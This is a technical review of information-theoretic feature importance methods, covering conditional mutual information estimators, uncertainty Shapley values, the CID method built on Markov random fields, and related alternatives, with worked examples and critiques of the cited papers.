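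Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict between three properties that ordinary mutual information has: non-negativity, a chain rule for the target, and indifference to how values are labelled. Their proof takes two fair bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the target $(X_1, W)$, where $W = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$. It calculates the redundancy about the target in two orders:

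- **$X_1$ before $W$.** The features share no information about $X_1$, because $X_2$ is independent of it. Once $X_1$ is known, the feature $X_1$ has nothing to add about $W$, so the features share no information about $W$ either. The total is 0.
- **$W$ before $X_1$.** Neither feature alone reveals anything about $W$. Once $W$ is known, each feature determines $X_1$, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1.

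The two targets differ only in the order of their components, so their totals should be equal. Any two of the three properties can hold together, but not all three, so a researcher has to give one up.

The number of parts also grows much faster than the number of equations. Three features give 18 parts and 7 equations, and four give 166 parts and 15 equations.

Hi-Fi, a feature importance method, avoids the full decomposition. It calculates $I(X_j;Y \mid X_S)$ for different coalitions $S$ and reports three numbers for each feature:

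- the unique part, which is the smallest value over all coalitions;
- the redundant part, which is $I(X_j;Y)$ minus the smallest value;
- the synergistic part, which is the largest value minus $I(X_j;Y)$.

The unique part is the minimum that Zheng and Raskutti use in MinShap, calculated with log loss. For each XOR bit, Hi-Fi gives 0 unique, 0 redundant and 1 synergistic, so an analyst can see that the feature matters even though its minimum is zero. In practice, Hi-Fi finds the coalitions with a greedy search that adds one feature at a time, so it can miss a synergy in which no single addition helps. With more than two features, Hi-Fi's scores often cannot all belong to one non-negative decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues found this conflict in 21% to 100% of cases in random distributions with three or four features.

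### Estimating conditional mutual information from data

If every variable takes only a few values, an analyst can replace the probabilities in the formulas with observed frequencies. This makes irrelevant features look informative, because chance differences between frequencies count as information. For a yes/no feature and target, the estimate for an irrelevant feature averages about

$$\frac{2^k}{2n}\ \text{nats},$$

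where $n$ is the number of rows and $k$ is the number of yes/no features in the conditioning set. With 1,000 rows, this is 0.0005 nats with no conditioning and 0.016 nats with five conditioning features, almost a fifth of the 0.087 nats that $X_1$ contributes in the earlier example. The formula needs many rows for each combination of values. Ten conditioning features have 1,024 combinations, which leaves about one row for each, and a single row cannot show any dependence.

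**Nearest neighbours.** For continuous variables, the standard estimator extends a method by Kraskov and colleagues, as *CCMI* (2019) explains. It works as follows:

1. For each row, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, comparing the feature, the target and the conditioning features together. The distance between two rows is the largest difference in any one variable.
2. Count the rows within that distance when comparing only the conditioning features ($n_S$), those plus the feature ($n_{jS}$), and those plus the target ($n_{YS}$).
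3. Calculate $\psi(k) + \psi(n_S) - \psi(n_{jS}) - \psi(n_{YS})$ and average it over all rows. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm.

Suppose that $k = 5$ and $n_S = 100$, and that 20 of those 100 rows are also close in the feature and 25 in the target. If the feature and the target were unrelated among these rows, about $100 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 5$ rows would be close in both. This equals $k$, so the estimate is about zero. If only 10 rows were close in the feature, the expected number would be 2.5, and the estimate would be about $\ln(5/2.5) = \ln 2 = 0.69$ nats.

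The method needs each row's nearest neighbours to be close to it. If 1,000 rows are spread evenly, a cube containing five of them covers 7% of each variable's range with two variables, 59% with ten and 77% with 20. Neighbours that far apart can differ substantially in the conditioning features, so a redundant feature can get a positive score. They also obscure the relationship between the feature and the target, which lowers the score of a relevant feature. According to *Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019), the number of rows required can be arbitrarily large. The paper proposes learning a transformation of the features that places rows close together only if they carry similar information about the target.

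**Classifiers.** Another approach trains a classifier to tell real rows from rows in which one variable has been shuffled. If the classifier gives a row an 80% chance of being real, the row is about four times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data. The average logarithm of this ratio over real rows estimates mutual information. By the chain rule, a difference between two such estimates gives conditional mutual information:

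$$I(X_j;Y \mid X_S) = I(X_j;Y,X_S) - I(X_j;X_S).$$

**Neural bounds.** A neural network $T$ can also estimate mutual information by maximising a lower bound on it:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[T(X,Y)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(X,Y)}\right].$$

Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) uses this bound, and *MINERVA* (2025) applies neural estimation of this kind to feature selection. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested several neural estimators on 500-dimensional $X$ and $Y$ that shared 4 bits of information through ten hidden variables. The estimate on test rows rose during training and then fell as the network overfitted, so the result depends on when training stops. With abundant data, the two best estimators, InfoNCE and SMILE, recovered the true value from all 500 dimensions, although InfoNCE estimates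 have an upper limit. In low dimensions, according to the paper, there is little reason to prefer neural networks to nearest neighbours or correlations.

Accurate estimates of mutual information can still give poor estimates of conditional mutual information. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the importance of $X_1$ is $0.347 - 0.260 = 0.087$. A 10% error in the first term alone changes the result by 40%.

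Some benchmarks also avoid the difficulty of conditioning. *MIST* (2025) trains an estimator in advance and compares it with nearest neighbours and MINE on a feature selection task with 32 independent normal features. The target is the sum of two of them. Each of these two has 0.347 nats of mutual information with the target and the others have none, so the right features can be selected without conditioning.

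Two methods from 2026 reduce the number of conditioning variables. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) compresses the remaining variables into a short list of numbers and conditions on that. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, condition only on a small neighbourhood $\Phi$ of features that depend strongly on $X_j$. They divide the result by the information that the feature and its neighbours carry together:

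$$\mathrm{MCIR}_j = \frac{I(Z;X_j \mid X_\Phi)}{I(Z;X_j,X_\Phi)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the model's output. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for a feature that its neighbours make redundant. If $Z$ is the target instead, the scores in the example are $0.087/0.347 = 0.25$ for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

Sengupta and colleagues found the clearest advantage over other methods in simulations with added near-duplicate features. Results on real data, including smartphone activity recognition and Norwegian electricity demand, were mixed. The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of importance. A feature whose neighbours carry no information scores 1 even if it carries very little itself. Because the XOR bits are independent, neither belongs to the other's neighbourhood, so the method assigns no information to either.

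In *Information-theoretic Quantification of High-order Feature Effects in Classification Problems*, Lazic, Barà and colleagues (2025) use conditional mutual information to calculate Hi-Fi scores for classifiers. They report that their estimator recovers the theoretically expected results.

### Shapley values for uncertainty

Ordinary Shapley values explain why a prediction is high or low. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to explain why it is certain or uncertain. In the paper's example, $X$ and $Z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is normal with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so $Z$ gets an ordinary Shapley value of zero, although it determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

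They replace the expected prediction with the expected entropy of the model's predicted distribution:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(Y \mid X = x) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

In this formula, $X$ stands for all the features. In the example, the entropy is $1.419 + \ln z$ nats, and its average over all rows is 0.419. The Shapley value of $Z$ is therefore $1 + \ln z$, and that of the feature $X$ is 0. If $z = 0.1$, the value for $Z$ is −1.30, so $Z$ makes the prediction more certain than average. If $z = 0.9$, the value is 0.89, so $Z$ makes the prediction less certain than average.

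Watson and colleagues also consider the value function $-H(Y \mid x_S)$, for which a surplus contribution is a local version of conditional mutual information. The resulting Shapley values, averaged over all rows, are the SAGE values of the best predictor under log loss. But a local value can be negative even for a very informative feature. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, but 50% of those with a certain symptom do. Learning that a patient has the symptom raises the entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, so the symptom scores −0.92 bits. Under a related value function, which measures how far the prediction with only the features in $S$ is from the full prediction, the symptom scores 2.33 bits. The choice between the two value functions depends on whether the analyst cares about certainty or about how much a feature changes the predicted probabilities.

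Watson and colleagues prove that, for all of these value functions except the expected entropy, a feature's surplus contribution to $S$ is zero in every row if and only if the feature and the target are conditionally independent given $X_S$. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property, as the zero score of $Z$ shows.

The total uncertainty also has two sources, noise in the data and disagreement about the right model. An ensemble of models can separate them. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.325. The difference of 0.368 comes from their disagreement, and more training data could reduce it. Shapley values can divide either part among the features.

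Watson and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with ten independent features, five of which affected only the target's average and five only its variance. They trained boosted trees on 2,000 rows to predict the average, and a second model to predict the size of the errors. In each model, the Shapley values of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero. In a harder version with 5,000 training rows, they deleted up to half of the feature values at random. With half the values missing, the feature ranking still separated relevant from irrelevant features with an area under the curve of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance.

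These tests used independent features, so they avoid the difficulty of sampling from conditional distributions. Watson and colleagues also compared several samplers in a simulation with correlated normal features. Samplers that modelled the dependence between features were more accurate when the correlation was high, but no sampler was best in every case. The task is harder than estimating ordinary Shapley values because the variance must itself be estimated from another model's errors.

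## Estimating shared information with a Markov random field

Shuffling one of several overlapping features may hardly affect a model's accuracy, because the other features "cover" part of its information. *Covered Information Disentanglement* (Pereira, Stroes and colleagues, AAAI 2022) presents CID, a method that estimates the size of the covered part and raises the feature's permutation importance to make up for it. CID thus tries to give back the credit that a feature shares with others, whereas CFI and LOCO remove it.

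### Covered information

Covered information is the co-information from the previous section with all the other features treated as one variable, $C_i = I(X_i;Y) - I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})$. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.260 nats for each feature, which is 75% of $I(X_1;Y)$ and all of $I(X_2;Y)$.

The first term involves only two variables and is easy to estimate, but the second involves all of them. With 50 features and the target sorted into ten bins each, there are $10^{51}$ combinations of values, far too many to estimate their probabilities from observed frequencies. CID therefore assumes that the joint distribution has a simpler structure.

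### Markov random fields

A Markov random field is a probability distribution written as a product of factors:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_c \psi_c(x_c).$$

Each factor $\psi_c$, also called a potential, takes the values of a few variables and returns a positive number, which is larger for values that tend to occur together. In the corresponding graph, a line joins any two variables that share a factor, so the variables in one factor form a clique, a group in which every variable is joined to every other. A variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours, which are the variables joined to it.

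Suppose a Markov random field for houses has one factor linking the number of rooms and floor area, another linking floor area and price, and none linking the number of rooms and price. The number of rooms and price are still correlated, because both vary with area. But once the area is known, the number of rooms gives no further information about the price.

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To calculate it, we multiply the factors together for each possible combination of values and add up the results. For two yes/no variables and a factor that is 2 if they match and 1 if they differ, $Z = 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6$, so the probability that both are "yes" is 2/6. For the 51 variables with ten bins each, $Z$ has $10^{51}$ terms. In most large fields, nobody can calculate $Z$ exactly.

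### Why the partition function cancels

The main result of Pereira and colleagues is that CID does not need $Z$ to calculate conditional mutual information. Let $r$ stand for the values of all the features other than $X_i$. Conditional mutual information is the average over rows of

$$\ell = \log\frac{p(x_i,y,r)\;p(r)}{p(x_i,r)\;p(y,r)}.$$

Each factor of the field belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it contains $X_i$, $Y$, both or neither. For a fixed $r$, multiplying the factors in each group gives:

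- $d(x_i)$, from the factors that contain $X_i$ but not $Y$;
- $e(y)$, from the factors that contain $Y$ but not $X_i$;
- $f(x_i,y)$, from the factors that contain both;
- $g$, from the factors that contain neither.

Let $\mathbf d$ and $\mathbf e$ list the values of $d$ and $e$ for every possible $x_i$ and $y$, and let $\mathbf F$ be the table of all values of $f$. Its row for the actual $x_i$ is $\mathbf F_x$ and its column for the actual $y$ is $\mathbf F_y$. Summing over the variables that do not appear in each probability gives

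$$p(x_i,y,r) = \frac{g\,d(x_i)\,f(x_i,y)\,e(y)}{Z}, \qquad p(r) = \frac{g\,\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F\mathbf e}{Z},$$

$$p(x_i,r) = \frac{g\,d(x_i)\,(\mathbf F_x\mathbf e)}{Z}, \qquad p(y,r) = \frac{g\,e(y)\,(\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F_y)}{Z}.$$

The ratio has two of these probabilities on top and two below, so $Z$, $g$, $d(x_i)$ and $e(y)$ all cancel:

$$\ell = \log\frac{f\,(\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F\,\mathbf e)}{(\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F_y)(\mathbf F_x\,\mathbf e)}, \qquad C_i = I(X_i;Y) - \mathbb{E}[\ell].$$

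An earlier workshop paper with the same main title, *Covered Information Disentanglement* (Pereira, Bastos and colleagues, 2020), has a plus sign in front of the average, but the proof in its supplement leads to a minus sign.

For example, suppose that $X_i$ and $Y$ are yes/no variables and that for one row

$$\mathbf F = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf d = (1,3), \qquad \mathbf e = (1,1).$$

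If $X_i = Y = 1$, then $f = 2$, $\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F\mathbf e = 12$, $\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F_y = 1 + 6 = 7$ and $\mathbf F_x\mathbf e = 1 + 2 = 3$. The local term is $\ln(24/21) = 0.134$ nats. The table gives all four possible outcomes for the same values of the other features:

| $X_i$ | $Y$ | $d \times f \times e$ | Probability | Local term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/12 | 0.470 |
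| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 | −0.560 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3/12 | −0.223 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6/12 | 0.134 |

The average, weighted by probability, is 0.043 nats. Individual terms can be negative, although the average cannot.

If no factor contains both $X_i$ and $Y$, every entry of $\mathbf F$ is 1 and the local term is $\log 1 = 0$. CID then counts all the feature's information as covered, however strongly the feature is correlated with the target.

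The cancellation does not help with $I(X_i;Y)$. Calculating it from the field would mean summing over all the other variables, so CID estimates it separately from the data. Covered information is therefore the difference between estimates from two different methods, and their errors may not cancel.

With $B$ bins per variable, calculating $\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F\mathbf e$ takes about $B^2$ multiplications per row, so one feature takes $O(SB^2)$ multiplications over $S$ rows, or about 10,000 for 100 rows and ten bins. This count leaves out the multiplications needed to build $\mathbf d$ and $\mathbf e$, one for each neighbour and bin. If no factor contains more than two variables, $\mathbf F$ is the same for every row. The calculations for different features can run in parallel.

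### Gaussian fields and the graphical lasso

CID still needs the graph and the factors. If the variables are jointly normal, both come from the precision matrix $\Lambda$, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The normal density is proportional to a product of one factor for each variable and one for each pair:

$$\psi_s(x_s) = \exp\left(-\tfrac12\Lambda_{ss}x_s^2 + \eta_s x_s\right), \qquad \psi_{st}(x_s,x_t) = \exp\left(-\Lambda_{st}x_s x_t\right),$$

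where $\eta = \Lambda\mu$ and $\mu$ contains the averages. (Pereira and colleagues write the pair factor with an extra ½, which is correct only if the product counts each pair twice.) If an entry $\Lambda_{st}$ is zero, the pair factor is always 1, so the graph has no line between the two variables and they are conditionally independent given the rest.

In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, the precision matrix is:

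| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 6.26 | −4.74 | −1 |
| $X_2$ | −4.74 | 5.26 | 0 |
| $Y$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

$X_2$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.64, but their entry is zero because $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

Inverting a covariance matrix estimated from data almost never gives exact zeros, and the inverse does not exist if there are more variables than rows. CID therefore uses the graphical lasso of Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, which finds the matrix that minimises

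$$-\log\det\Lambda + \mathrm{tr}(S\Lambda) + \rho\lVert\Lambda\rVert_1.$$

Here $S$ is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how badly $\Lambda$ fits the data, and the third penalises the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The penalty sets many entries exactly to zero, and a larger $\rho$ gives a sparser graph. Pereira and colleagues choose $\rho$ by cross-validation.

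The penalty probably makes CID overestimate covered information. The penalty removes some entries and shrinks the rest, which weakens the estimated direct link between a feature and the target. The estimate of conditional information is then too low, so the correction adds back too much importance.

A Gaussian field also cannot represent interactions. In the XOR example, each bit has zero correlation with the target and with the other bit, so the precision matrix is diagonal. The field therefore estimates each bit's conditional information as 0 bits instead of 1. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian fields may be too simple for complex relationships. But the cancellation works for any field, and the workshop paper suggests fitting more flexible ones with score matching or noise-contrastive estimation, neither of which requires $Z$.

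In the last preparatory step, CID divides each variable into bins, because the entropy of a continuous variable lacks some useful properties of ordinary entropy. It approximates the probability of a bin by the bin's width times the density at the bin's mean value. If all the bins of a feature have the same width, the widths cancel too.

### From covered information to a corrected score

The workshop paper used a simple correction. It divided permutation importance by the share of the feature's information that the others do not cover:

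$$\text{corrected importance} = \frac{\mathrm{PFI}_i}{1 - C_i/I(X_i;Y)}.$$

The 2022 version replaces this formula with a map learned from the data. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the rows and calculate the permutation importance of every feature in each.
2. Estimate the graph and the factors from the features and the target.
3. For every feature and row, calculate the local mutual information, $\log\frac{p(x_i,y)}{p(x_i)p(y)}$, and subtract the local term $\ell$ to get the local covered information.
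4. In each subset, add up the positive and the negative local values separately and divide by the number of rows. Positive values count as redundant and negative ones as synergistic. Doing this for both mutual and covered information gives four numbers per feature.
5. Fit a map $\phi$ that predicts permutation importance from the four numbers.
6. Set the redundant covered information to zero, keep the other three numbers, and use the map's prediction as the corrected importance.

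Step 6 estimates how important a feature would be if no other feature overlapped with it. Keeping the synergistic part should, in principle, preserve credit for features that matter only in combination with others.

Splitting by sign does not reliably separate redundancy from synergy. Suppose the target equals the XOR of two fair bits in 90% of rows and the opposite value in the other 10%. Neither bit alone has any information about the target, so there is no redundancy. But in the 10% of rows where the target is flipped, the local term is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The local covered information is then +2.32 bits, and CID counts $0.1 \times 2.32 = 0.23$ bits as redundancy.

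A feature's corrected importance is the map's prediction from its information values, so the feature's own permutation importance affects it only through the fitting of the map. Two features with the same four information values get the same score, even if the model relies heavily on one and ignores the other. Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that the scores depend less on the particular model.

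### Tests on simulated data

The workshop paper tested CID on 5,000 rows from a normal distribution with seven features. $X_0$ and $X_1$ had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.3 with the target. $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ had correlations of 0.7 with one another and 0.4 with the target. Correlations between the two groups were 0.1, and $X_5$ and $X_6$ were irrelevant. Pereira and colleagues took the true order to be $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ first, then $X_0$ and $X_1$, then $X_5$ and $X_6$. CID recovered this order, but permutation importance underrated $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$.

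This true order is simply the order of the features' correlations with the target, so ranking them by correlation alone would also have passed the test. For the best possible predictor, the size of the correction can be calculated from the correlations:

| | $X_0$, $X_1$ | $X_2$, $X_3$, $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Share of information not covered | 41% | 8% |
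| Corrected by the workshop formula | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Permutation importance as the only feature in the model | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The correction ranks the groups in the intended order but scores the second group too high. Each feature in that group gets 0.59, almost twice the score it would have in a model with no other features.

The 2022 paper used 2,000 rows and seven features with other distributions. For example, $X_1$ was uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ was the product of $X_3$ and $X_4$, and $X_7$ was a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −5 and 5. In each row, a random draw set the target equal to one of the features or to the sum of a few. The features entered the target in these shares of rows:

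| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | $X_6$ | $X_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |

Pereira and colleagues treated this order as the true ranking. They trained extremely randomized trees, a variant of random forests, on 200 random splits of the data and used Bayesian regression as the map. Permutation importance gave every feature except $X_1$ similar scores near zero. CID put all seven in the right order and gave $X_5$ and $X_6$ similar scores. A 2021 preprint of the paper reports that CID also succeeded with 800 rows and six features.

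The shares describe how the target was made, but a feature's effect on prediction error also depends on how much the feature varies. On the original scale, the best predictor under squared error is the sum of the features weighted by their shares. With this predictor, permutation importance is 0.02 for $X_1$, which has the largest share, and 0.25 for $X_7$, which has the smallest. Pereira and colleagues converted the data to normal distributions, which evens out the spreads, but they do not show that the features' order by share then matches their order by importance.

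### The test on blood proteins

In the main test on real data, Pereira and colleagues predicted heart attacks from blood proteins, using data from EPIC-Norfolk, a long-running health study. They used the 100 participants who had a heart attack within 1,500 days of giving blood, and kept the 50 proteins that were individually most closely associated with the outcome. They trained gradient-boosted survival models on 100 random splits, with ten bins per protein.

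Instead of a general regression, they used a formula for the map. With $R_C$ for the redundant covered information and $R_I$ for the redundant mutual information, it is

$$\mathrm{PFI}_i = \text{true importance}_i \times c \times \left(1 - \frac{R_C}{R_I}\right).$$

The constant $c$ applies only to features with some redundant covered information.

To assess the rankings, they retrained the model on many subsets and measured the correlation between its performance and the sum of the importance scores in each subset. They also trained models on the top 10 to 35 proteins of each ranking and measured the models' squared error.

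| Method | Correlation | Error with top proteins | Seconds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.879 | 0.2801 ± 0.0098 | 18.8 |
| Permutation importance | 0.870 | 0.2824 ± 0.0107 | 0.78 |
| SAGE | 0.850 | 0.2858 ± 0.0064 | 42,179 |
| Each protein on its own | 0.819 | 0.2947 ± 0.0090 | 0.0008 |
| Importance built into the trees | 0.722 | 0.2900 ± 0.0087 | not given |

CID has the best result in both columns, but its lead over permutation importance is small. Its error is 0.0023 lower, while each error has a spread of about 0.01. The correlations differ by 0.009 and have no stated uncertainty. The data therefore do not show that CID ranks proteins better than permutation importance. Its advantage over scoring each protein on its own is larger.

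Pereira and colleagues also tuned the constant $c$, trying seven values of $1/c$ from 1.2 to 2.4. All of these put $c$ below 1, which contradicts their requirement that $c$ be at least 1. They do not say what criterion they used to choose a value or whether they chose it on separate patients. A larger $1/c$ raises the scores of overlapping proteins relative to any that do not overlap, so the tuning may have contributed to CID's small lead.

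The large difference is in computing time. One cycle took almost 12 hours with SAGE and 19 seconds with CID, so CID was about 2,200 times faster. It was still 24 times slower than permutation importance. With 50 proteins, computing $\mathbf d^\top\mathbf F\mathbf e$ takes only about 500,000 multiplications, so most of the 19 seconds probably went to other steps, such as estimating the graph.

Pereira and colleagues also asked cardiovascular experts to comment on the rankings. CID ranked the proteins TRAIL-R2, PSP-D and IL2-RA two or more places higher than permutation importance did, and earlier studies had linked all three to heart disease or mortality. It ranked SELL and PCOLCE five and seven places lower, and neither had a known major role. This is weak evidence, because the experts saw the rankings before commenting. Published links also tend to involve proteins that predict well on their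 own, which favours any method that moves the ranking closer to one based on each feature alone.

The workshop paper has a similar comparison for early-stage diabetes. CID ranked excessive thirst and urination, weight loss and blurred vision highly, all recognised symptoms of high blood sugar. CID's ranking was closer to the mutual information between each symptom and the diagnosis than permutation importance's ranking was.

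### Whether permutation importance needs this correction

CID assumes that a feature's permutation importance equals its total importance minus the part that other features cover. This is not true for a fixed model. The earlier formula for linear models has no correlation term, and Gregorutti and colleagues prove the same for any model that adds up separate functions of the features.

The workshop correction therefore gives back credit that the feature never lost. For the model $f(x) = x_1$, the permutation importance of $X_1$ is always 2, but the corrected score depends on how closely the unused feature $X_2$ resembles it:

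| Correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Permutation importance of $X_1$ | Corrected score of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 70 |

The assumption is more reasonable for models that spread their reliance over similar features, as random forests do. But covered information depends only on the data, so it is the same whether a model uses one of two near-copies or both. Chamma and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that permutation importance typically overestimates the importance of correlated features. The simulations in the first section showed both underestimates and overestimates, and because the correction can only raise scores, it makes overestimates worse.

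Pereira and colleagues suggest replacing permutation importance with a score from retraining the model, to avoid impossible rows. This also makes their assumption more accurate, since LOCO really does fall when features overlap. But the correction then has little left to do. If importance is measured in information, the score to correct is $I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})$, and dividing it by the uncovered share gives

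$$\frac{I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})\,/\,I(X_i;Y)} = I(X_i;Y).$$

This is the feature's mutual information with the target on its own, which CID has already estimated to calculate the covered information. The closer match with one-feature-at-a-time rankings follows largely from the formula, though Pereira and colleagues treat it as evidence that permutation importance underrates correlated features. The formula also shares the weakness of such rankings. As Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out, a variable can score highly on its own merely because it is correlated with the real signal.

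The division fails altogether for a fully covered feature. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, $X_2$ has a permutation importance of 0 and an uncovered share of 0, so the formula from the protein test becomes

$$0 = \text{true importance} \times c \times 0.$$

Any value of the true importance satisfies this equation. This problem is common in practice because the graphical lasso is designed to remove lines from the graph, and every feature without a line to the target is fully covered.

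A regression map avoids dividing by zero but has to extrapolate, because it learns from features that overlap and then predicts importance for features with no redundancy. In highly correlated data, where the correction matters most, few or no features have close to zero redundancy. The 200 splits in the 2022 simulation provide many points for the fit, but they come from only seven features. Pereira and colleagues suggest adding two reference points: the importance of shuffling all the features together, which leaves no other feature to compensate, and the importance of an empty set.

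### Other methods that give shared credit back

CID seems to have had little influence. No later study appears to have tested it independently or applied it to new data. The public code, JBPereira's *CID*, has ten commits, no releases and one demonstration script, which uses the simulated data. Du and colleagues omit CID from a table comparing eight families of importance measures, although their own method, disentangled feature importance, has the same aim. Their method also provides confidence intervals and gives a definite answer for features that are exact copies of each other.

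Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others but the relationship between the features and the target stayed the same. They call the answer decorrelated LOCO:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(m(X_j, X'_{-j}) - m_0(X'_{-j})\big)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}.$$

Here $X'_{-j}$ comes from a separate row, $m$ is the best predictor, and $m_0$ is its average over the marginal distribution of $X_j$. In a linear model, this score is the squared coefficient, which is also half the permutation importance divided by the feature's variance. So the score that Verdinelli and Wasserman consider free of correlation is essentially the one CID is meant to correct.

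They call the removal of correlation a "Faustian bargain" because the calculation needs predictions for rows that hardly ever occur. In a simulation where another feature was about three times the square of the feature under study, decorrelated LOCO was far too low. For exact copies, they argue that the data cannot identify the importance and that a confidence interval of infinite length is an honest result. They recommend LOCO divided by the feature's conditional variance as the simplest reliable choice. For overlapping features, they also suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the feature most correlated with the group, and calculating LOCO for the group at each step. This avoids choosing a threshold for which features belong together. Pereira and colleagues give the need for such a threshold as one reason against shuffling correlated features as a group.

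*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) takes the largest surplus contribution that a feature makes to any coalition, whereas MinShap takes the minimum. Adding a copy of a feature therefore cannot lower that feature's score. The paper proves that this is the only measure satisfying three axioms. One of them, elimination, requires that removing a feature never raises the importance of another. Finding the maximum over every coalition of 50 features would require training about $10^{15}$ models.

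Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, reduce this computation by changing the other features instead of searching over subsets of them. They remove everything in the other features that depends on $X_j$, then measure how much accuracy improves when $X_j$ is added to what remains. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, scoring $X_2$ means replacing $X_1$ with $X_1 - 0.9X_2$, which lowers the squared error by 0.19. Adding $X_2$ brings the reduction to 1, so $X_2$ scores 0.81. If all the variables are jointly normal, linear regression removes the dependence perfectly. If the data also have no coincidental independences, Janssen and colleagues prove that a feature scores above zero exactly when it causes the target, is caused by it, or shares a common cause with it.

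The table compares the scores in the example with a correlation of 0.9, under squared error:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| CID, workshop formula | 8 | undefined |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution importance | 1 | 0.81 |
| Ultra-marginal importance | 1 | 0.81 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.595 | 0.405 |

The values 1 and 0.81 are also the reductions in error from each feature on its own, but the two methods that produce them can differ from that simple score when features interact. For example, if the target is the XOR of two bits, each bit alone scores 0 under log loss, but both methods give it the full 1 bit. According to Janssen and colleagues, marginal contribution importance underrates correlated features that interact, and it can give positive scores to features unrelated to the target.

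## Using a dependence graph to skip Shapley terms

With ten features, the conditional Shapley value of one feature averages 512 surplus contributions, but many of them may be exactly zero. For the best predictor, the contribution of $X_j$ to $S$ is zero whenever $X_j$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $X_S$. An algorithm given these independences can set the corresponding terms to zero without computing them.

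The earlier chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, where each variable is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, has 12 surplus contributions. Five of them are zero:

| Features already known | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $X_1$ | – | 1 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | – | 1 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | – |
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | – | – | 1 |
| $X_1$, $X_3$ | – | 0 | – |
| $X_2$, $X_3$ | 0 | – | – |

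Any coalition that contains $X_3$ has the same value as $X_3$ alone, and any coalition that contains $X_2$ but not $X_3$ has the same value as $X_2$ alone. The eight coalitions therefore have only four different values. A chain of 20 features would have 21 different values instead of about a million. Coalitions can be grouped in a similar way for causal Shapley values, where the graph also changes the quantity being computed. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) use this grouping to avoid repeated work.

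### d-separation

In the chain, it is easy to see which variables are independent. For larger directed graphs, a rule called d-separation gives the answer. It examines every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the known variables block it. Three patterns can occur along a path:

- In a **chain**, $A \to B \to C$, knowing $B$ blocks the path.
- In a **fork**, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, knowing $B$ also blocks the path.
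- In a **collider**, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the path is blocked unless $B$ or one of its effects is known.

A set $S$ d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Treating d-separation as equivalent to conditional independence requires two assumptions. The Markov property means every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the data. Faithfulness means the data contain no other conditional independences, such as ones that arise because two effects cancel.

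A graph can identify which terms are zero even if its arrows do not show true causes. For example, the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ and its reverse imply the same independences, so both identify the same five zeros. Computing causal scores, however, requires the correct directions.

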